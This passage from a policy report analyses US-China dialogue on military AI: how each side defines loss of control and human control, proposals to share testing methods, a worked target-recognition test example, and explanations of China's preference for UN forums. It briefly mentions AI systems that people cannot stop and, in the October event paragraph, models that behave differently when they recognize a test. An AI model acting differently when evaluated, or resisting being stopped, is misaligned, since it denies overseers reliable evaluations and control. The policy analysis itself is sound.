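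Li's entry, quoting a Chinese safety framework, also covers losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, for instance when a terrorist obtains instructions from a chatbot. Americans would normally call this misuse, so a meeting on "loss of control" could bring together American specialists in rogue AI and Chinese specialists in terrorism.

Comparing the two definitions shows that the officials working out the incident channel need at least two categories, one for systems that do the wrong thing and another for systems that people can't stop. The comparison doesn't establish which definition is better, and neither binds a government.

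The entries on "meaningful human control" also differ. The Chinese-language glossary translates the phrase as "purposeful human control" and notes that it is not an official military term. The Chinese experts take it to mean that a person confirms the target before a strike, which is stricter than anything China has proposed in the CCW. The American definition requires both an informed decision by the operator and a weapon designed and tested to allow effective control. An American could therefore raise testing as part of human control, and a Chinese colleague might not see the connection.

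### What the participants have proposed

Kahl has made the most direct proposal for sharing test methods, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays by members of both teams. He wants the United States and China to exchange their principles for testing and validating military AI and how they document the process, but "not code". The exchange would cover AI in surveillance, command and weapons. He also suggests that the two countries classify failures in the same way, notify each other before exercises with drone swarms, and report the safety lessons afterward.

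Kahl acknowledges that outsiders can rarely tell whether a drone runs AI, and that the same software may sit in civilian and military networks. Checking an agreement would therefore require so much openness that each side might fear espionage. Exchanging test principles partly avoids this problem because nobody has to inspect a drone, but neither side could be sure that the other tests as it claims.

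His Chinese colleagues are more cautious. In the same essays, Sun Chenghao of CISS wants detailed logs of AI errors, such as a drone misidentifying a target, but does not suggest that the two militaries exchange them. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, proposes that each country identify the areas too sensitive for cooperation and begin with safety principles and best practices in other areas. In the June 2026 collection, Sun advises deepening existing principles on military matters "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation".

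Qi goes somewhat further there and describes what a crisis channel could do. The two sides would use it to establish whether an apparent AI malfunction is real, whether it is spreading and whether someone has faked it, leaving blame for later. Each side would send a short message giving the time, the affected sector, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem. Qi sees test sharing as a more distant step and would limit it to particular practices.

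The Chinese authors are cautious because of distrust, secrecy and the difficulty of verification. They also support work in the UN, but none of them objects to a bilateral exchange on testing on the grounds that the subject belongs there.

Most other proposals in 2026 concerned civilian models. In September, Xiao called for a joint technical working group on evaluating advanced models before release, with meetings online or in third countries. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote that scientists would need some assurance that taking part would not lead to a visa refusal later. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) likewise wanted the official talks to be a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations, and to include real technical experts. At a Brookings event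 in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on testing models that may behave differently when they recognize a test (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

### Sharing one test method

A test of target recognition in unfamiliar conditions shows how much two rivals could share. Suppose an army's engineers deliberately train a program only on summer pictures of vehicles, then test it on 1,000 winter pictures of armored vehicles and 1,000 of civilian ones.

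In summer the program recognizes 98 percent of the armored vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of the civilian ones for armor. In winter it recognizes 80 percent of the armored vehicles and mistakes 8 percent of the civilian ones. It still classifies about 86 percent of the winter pictures correctly, but in an area with 10 armored vehicles and 200 civilian ones, it would pick out 8 armored vehicles and 16 civilian ones in winter, so two out of three targets would be civilian. In summer it would pick out about 10 armored vehicles and 2 civilian ones.

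The engineers would also want to know whether the program detects that snow is unfamiliar and refers the decision to a person. If they then add winter pictures to the training data, they can no longer use winter to test how the program handles unexpected conditions, and they need a new condition, such as smoke or flooding.

Before comparing such tests, the two sides would have to agree on what they are testing. The American glossary, which follows Pentagon principles, defines a reliable system as one that passes tests within its specified uses. The Chinese experts expect it to work "under various conditions", resist some malicious attacks and have a fallback when something goes badly wrong. The summer program could therefore meet the American definition if its use in snow were forbidden, but still be unreliable under the Chinese one. The Chinese definition of target identification also includes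 telling friend from foe, so a program that recognized a tank but not whose it was would not meet that definition.

The table gives a rough estimate of what each forum could handle.

| Part of the test | UN meeting | Official bilateral talks | Unofficial talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principle of testing in unfamiliar conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procedure: what to withhold, how many trials, how to count errors | In outline | In detail, if both governments approve | In detail, with public pictures |
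| The pass mark and who may approve release | Only in general terms | Possibly | Only what is already public |
| The conditions an army actually tests | No | Perhaps a few | No |
| Results for a weapon in service | No | Very unlikely | No |

Diplomats at a UN meeting could agree that armies should test AI systems in unfamiliar conditions and report missed targets separately from false alarms. That would help countries with little testing experience while revealing almost no secrets. Washington objected to the 2025 resolution on military AI, so it would probably worry more about the guidance becoming an international standard than about secrecy. Beijing could easily support the principle but might not welcome questions about its own tests.

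An official bilateral channel could go deeper because the participants would know the real systems, but this would also give both sides more to lose. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines the risks of unofficial talks about advanced AI, and its analysis applies even more strongly here. If either country learned that the other's program failed in snow, it would know when to move its vehicles and what decoys to build. Revealing a strength is also risky, because the rival can invest in ways around it, and knowing more about the other side's abilities may make a government bolder.

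Technical exchange also risks helping the rival build better weapons. A test that exposes a failure in winter conditions shows engineers what to fix, and a program that better distinguishes buses from tanks is also a more effective weapon. The United States would worry about this more if its methods were ahead of China's. A 1999 law already bars the Pentagon from exchanges with the Chinese military that would inappropriately expose advanced capabilities. The Chinese experts write in their glossary that transparency must not harm national interests.

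Unofficial teams could avoid much of this by working on something neither army uses. Each could use the same open-source program and public pictures of cars and trucks, withhold the winter ones, run the test and compare results. If one team found an error rate of 8 percent and the other 3 percent, they would have to work out why, and would learn a good deal about each other's methods. Guest and Williams list some discussion of model evaluations as lower-risk. But the Americans would need legal advice before doing technical work with professors from a Chinese military university that has been under US export restrictions since 2015. The teams have not published any such joint test, and a successful one would not show how either military tests its weapons.

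### What UNIDIR offers

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives such experts a place to meet that neither country runs. Its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics includes experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council, Xiao among them. UNIDIR (2026) reports that the institute has also opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security to help states build expertise, hosts a Chinese fellow from CISS, and signed a partnership agreement with Tsinghua in the summer of 2026. None of this is a testing program, but the roundtable could discuss test procedures without asking any government to disclose results.

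The UN and unofficial tracks overlapped in Geneva that June. Xiao presented Chinese definitions of military AI terms at the UN's informal exchanges. On June 17, the last day of the exchanges, the Chinese team met its Brookings counterparts there, according to CISS (2026). Xiao and Edelman then jointly described their dialogue at a UNIDIR conference. The glossary work had reached a UN audience, and Americans were there to discuss it even though their government had stayed away.

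Two weeks later, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, spoke to nearly 100 students and staff at Tsinghua. CISS's *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026) emphasizes his appeal for multilateralism and for human control throughout a system's life, and mentions audience questions about how to verify rules. It leaves out the moratorium he wanted China and the United States to discuss. The next day he joined a seminar there on managing the risks of military AI, which researchers from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences also attended, according to CISS (2026). Participants discussed whether confidence-building measures were feasible and how unofficial talks could support official ones.

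Yang reports that Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel who works at CISS, said at the lecture that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. Chinese diplomats at the UN would probably not say this, because they object to a few states making rules for the rest.

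## Why Beijing prefers UN forums

Zhou is retired and can speak more freely than serving Chinese officials, who argue that the UN is fairer because a rule is legitimate only if every state had a say in it. Scholars in China and abroad have suggested other motives. China may favor forums where it can block rules that would hamper its own weapons. It may refuse to follow rules that Washington wrote and want to write its own. Or it may want to leave general norms to the UN and settle nuclear and crisis matters directly with the other major powers.

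All four explanations could be partly true, but they predict different Chinese behavior when a UN majority supports a measure that would restrict Chinese weapons, or when an American draft contains nothing China objects to.

### A voice for every state

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that China was ready to work out "robust rules" for AI with all countries under the UN, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. Chinese scholars also favor the UN on practical grounds. *The United Nations as the “Main Channel” for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by Fudan University, describes AI governance as splitting into competing efforts and the UN as the body best placed to connect them. Xiao Qian, writing with Sisson and others, calls the current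 situation "governance anarchy" and wants countries to explore an authoritative mechanism under the UN.

There is a good case for wide membership because military AI can harm people in countries that do not build it. If a government that has joined no agreement buys loitering munitions and one hits a village across the border, a text with sixty endorsers may cover neither the buyer nor the victims.

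China also gains from making this argument. Huang points out that developing countries have far more say in the UN than in the G7 or the OECD, so Beijing can win their favor there while looking for support against American chip controls. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a short Indian commentary on the 2021 position paper, argues that China wants to appear responsible. Neither motive means that China's support for the principle is insincere, since governments often believe in principles that also benefit them.

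If China put universal participation above its own advantage, it would sometimes accept results it disliked because the members had chosen them, but it has not done so on AI in weapons. It abstained each time more than 150 states asked for progress on autonomous weapons, and it voted yes only on resolutions that required almost nothing of it. However, Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China has accepted some arms control treaties that constrained it.

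Chinese diplomats could reply that they never promised to follow majorities. They ask for rules based on "extensive consensus", and a treaty that the main military powers reject lacks that consensus. This position is consistent, but it gives China the same veto it would want if it only cared about protecting its weapons. It is also hard to reconcile with the two-thirds voting China accepted in its own World AI Cooperation Organization, although that body deals only with civilian AI, where losing a vote would matter less to the armed forces.

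### Room for Chinese weapons

In the Lieber Institute essay, Mako treats the CCW's consensus rule as a second layer of protection behind China's five-feature threshold, because China can object if other states try to lower the threshold. Mako sees no realistic prospect of outside pressure strong enough to change this.

China has weapons of its own to protect. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) names three Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, that can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. The paper found no published Chinese law or other measure against developing autonomous weapons.

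The diplomats' definition looks even narrower next to the Chinese military's own. According to Kania, a 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The definition China gave the CCW requires a weapon to kill "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", which excludes weapons that distinguish targets. A ban based on that definition would therefore miss almost every weapon the dictionary describes.

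If China wanted mainly to protect its programs, its support for a treaty should have weakened as those programs matured and negotiations came closer, and the record roughly fits this. In December 2016, China supported a binding protocol modeled on the one against blinding lasers. Its position paper of April 2018 left out that support and introduced the five features. A few days later, on April 13, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban after all, but only on using the weapons, which would still let armies develop and stockpile them. The Chinese air force announced a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms that same day. Bode and colleagues, who observed the expert group's meetings, later saw no urgency about a treaty in the Chinese delegation. By 2025, China wanted to wait until conditions were "mature".

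China supports some form of ban, while Russia and the United States oppose one to protect their weapons. Bode and colleagues think China's concern is mainly geopolitical. Many Chinese analysts regard the United States as ahead in this technology, and a ban might restrain a stronger rival. Kania suggests that Beijing may also hope to put pressure on democracies, where public opinion matters more.

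China's proposed ban is more likely to improve its reputation than to restrain a rival, and China gives up nothing by proposing it. A broad ban would make restraint a convincing explanation, but this one is too narrow to slow the Pentagon down.

### Is the vagueness deliberate?

Kania wrote within days of the 2018 announcements that China might be "strategically ambiguous" so that it could develop autonomous weapons while appearing to side with those who wanted to ban them. She connected this with the Chinese military's concept of legal warfare, the use of law to restrict an opponent and damage its standing.

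Kania, however, thought that Chinese talk of human control had some substance. China's army belongs to the Communist Party, has a highly centralized command, and hesitates to give even its officers much discretion. It therefore has its own reasons to keep machines under control, regardless of what Chinese diplomats say in Geneva.

Qiao-Franco and Bode's *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023) instead traces China's ambivalence to people working in the economy, science, defense and diplomacy, whose competing practices pull the country's position in different directions. On this view, the ambiguity could have arisen without anyone planning it. Bode and colleagues similarly describe Beijing as still working out how it wants to shape AI.

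The most recent study, *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), partly returns to Kania's view. It surveys official, military and academic writing in China and finds three common principles: using ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation with national security, basing ethics on each country's sovereignty rather than a universal standard, and defining human control as control led by the Party. But it also finds a lively debate about how to govern military AI, which does not look like indifference to ethics.

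If the vagueness came from disagreement inside the government, China's wording should shift over time and its officials should contradict one another. Roughly this happened in April 2018, when the position paper did not call for a treaty and the delegation asked for one days later. A deliberate policy would produce wording that stayed vague in the same convenient places, as China's has since 2018. The five features did not change through 2025, and China never explained what "appropriate" human involvement requires. But officials may also leave an old compromise alone to avoid reopening a quarrel between ministries, so stable wording does not prove there was a plan.

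China's position is vague about the weapons that armies are buying but quite exact about the ones it would ban, which hardly any army wants.

### Rules that Washington wrote

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a campaign by Chinese diplomats on AI governance. It cites a UN meeting on May 5, 2026, at which China's vice-minister of science and technology promoted the country's role in shaping UN-led work. Huang, too, thinks that speaking for developing countries may be a way for Beijing to build influence and advance its own agenda. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily journalist, makes a Chinese version of the argument in complaining about Western dominance.

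China seems to have rejected the Political Declaration at least partly because the United States drafted it. Araya and He (2024) note in *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI* that China stayed out of the declaration, although the text contradicted nothing in China's own 2021 paper, but endorsed the Call to Action, which others drafted, the same week. The Call to Action was also less demanding, however, which may be another reason China endorsed it.

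Other cases count against this explanation. China accepted the American resolution on civilian AI and the Lima sentence, and it declined the A Coruña text even though Washington had not led that effort. A narrower explanation fits the first two cases. China seems to object to groups that Washington convenes and would continue to run, but it can accept American wording where it has an equal say.

Some analysts thought China stayed out of the Declaration because it was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options, according to Wang's November 2023 report, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. But the Declaration would have limited those options very little.

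Beijing's wish to write its own rules is clearest in civilian AI, where it has founded an organization and published action plans. It has done much less on military AI. The General Assembly has voted on AI in weapons every year since 2023, and China has not proposed its own resolution on the subject, though it has drafted a treaty on weapons in space. If Beijing were determined to write the rules for military AI, it would probably have tried by now.

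### Some matters for the UN, others for Washington

Several Chinese scholars recommend both international rules and direct talks between major powers. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, writes that Chinese and American principles on military AI are "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit". Qi would combine a bilateral crisis channel and possible codes of conduct with wider rules made through the UN or the five permanent members of the Security Council. In the essays with Sisson, Sun Chenghao considers the UN useful for setting "baseline principles" and expects China and the United States to agree on technical standards for classifying risks. Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a similar Chinese view that the world urgently needs both international red lines and better communication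 among the major powers.

China has a practical reason to discuss nuclear matters with Washington because it fears that American AI could expose its nuclear launchers to attack. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, adds that AI might improve American defenses against any Chinese missiles that survived such an attack. A UN resolution would do little about either danger, because only the United States can decide how it uses its satellites and missiles.

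Under such a division, China would accept nuclear and crisis arrangements from Washington that it did not want from larger groups, and its UN papers would omit those subjects. The cases mostly fit this pattern. China declined the nuclear wording at the Seoul summit, which involved nearly 100 countries according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), and abstained on the UN's nuclear wording. It accepted the Lima commitment and the incident channel from Washington, and its April 2025 paper for the UN omits both subjects. However, the Lima wording was also narrower, so the setting may not have determined China's response.

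The division also seems less likely to be a deliberate policy because China would then have sought direct talks, whereas the Americans usually had to ask for them. In 2022, CSIS published *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI: China's Military Does Not Want to Talk*. The Lima sentence took a year of what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls "grinding diplomacy", and Washington also proposed the incident channel. China seems more likely to have been accepting modest American offers when relations were good enough than following a plan.

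The scholars do not draw a firm line between the two tracks. Sun, who would take the Lima commitment to the UN, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that cooperation between China and the United States is not meant to create a "G2" in which the two countries run world affairs, presumably because other countries might see it that way. Qi suggests the permanent five, which would leave out more than 180 UN members. These scholars evidently do not object to small groups in principle, at least when China belongs to them.

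### The same test for Washington

Chinese analysts say much the same about the United States as Western analysts say about China. Xiao Qian complains of "small yards with high fences", a common phrase for tight controls on a few key technologies, and of exclusive alliances with like-minded partners. In an article summarized by Geopolitechs, Jin thinks Washington wants to keep its lead and its freedom to deploy new systems, and prefers not to write standards with China. Jin also thinks Washington stays vague about autonomous weapons to leave room for gray-zone operations, and calls itself responsible to shift pressure onto its rivals.

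Bode and colleagues show that American diplomats described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a flexible term with no fixed level that applies everywhere. In their view, the phrase let Washington influence the debate without binding its own weapons development. China's reference to "appropriate" human involvement helps Beijing in the same way, by preserving its freedom of action. Bode and colleagues also expected Russia to stay out of any forum where it could not block proposals.

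Jin's complaint about small circles fits the Biden years better than the present. Even then, Washington opened the Declaration to every state, took a resolution on civilian AI to the General Assembly and voted for the Assembly's work on autonomous weapons. The Trump administration has since stopped convening the Declaration's endorsers, which suggests it does not want to make rules for military AI among allies. Kratsios also rejected global governance at the UN's dialogue on AI and seemed doubtful even about voluntary agreements, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. No other country took that position. Washington now appears to want fewer rules in any forum, though it still forms small groups on supply chains and chips.

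Jin also sees two obstacles that China and the United States share. First, neither can verify what the other does with secret military software. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer if both held back, but each fears the other will cheat. Second, technology changes faster than rules, so a declaration of general principles looks incomplete. The prisoner's dilemma is a good reason to hesitate over a binding limit, but a poor reason to refuse the A Coruña text, which was not binding. It is also odd to reject a text as too weak while resisting or postponing stronger ones.

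### What the cases can separate

The table sets the four explanations against seven decisions by China. "Neutral" means that the explanation would have allowed either choice.

| China's decision | Legitimacy | Protecting weapons | American authorship | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on autonomous weapons, 2023–2026 | Against, unless it means consensus | For | Neutral | Neutral |
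| Voted for the military AI resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | For | Neutral | Neutral | For |
| Co-sponsored the American resolution on civilian AI, 2024 | For | Neutral | Against | Neutral |
| Stayed out of the Political Declaration | For, weakly | Neutral | For | For, weakly |
| Declined the A Coruña text, 2026 | For, weakly | For, weakly | Against | For, weakly |
| Accepted the Lima commitment, 2024 | Neutral | For | Against | For |
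| Accepted voting in its own AI organization, 2026 | Against, if it means consensus | For | For | Neutral |

China's wish to protect its weapons is the best-supported explanation, especially for the votes and the definition. No case contradicts it, but this is partly because it predicts nothing about texts that place no burden on China, and most of these texts placed none. Russia and the United States also want to protect their weapons, so this motive cannot explain why China abstains in votes on autonomous weapons when they vote no. China probably abstains because it wants to keep the good opinion of developing countries.

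American authorship does not work as a general explanation. The narrower explanation, that China avoids groups Washington runs, still holds, but it depends heavily on a single case, the Declaration. The division of work is a fair description of what China has done since 2024, but the evidence cannot show whether Beijing planned it or accepted American offers one at a time. An unprompted Chinese proposal to Washington on AI and nuclear weapons would suggest that Beijing planned it.

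A sincere belief in consensus and the wish for a veto are the hardest motives to tell apart, because both lead China to support the CCW and to abstain when a majority moves ahead of the major powers. They would lead China to act differently only if every other major power accepted a rule that restricted weapons China wanted. China would then have to either join the consensus or block it. It could face that choice in 2028, when the CCW's expert group is due to recommend whether its instrument should be binding. If Russia or the United States objects first, as both did in 2026, China will again not have to choose.
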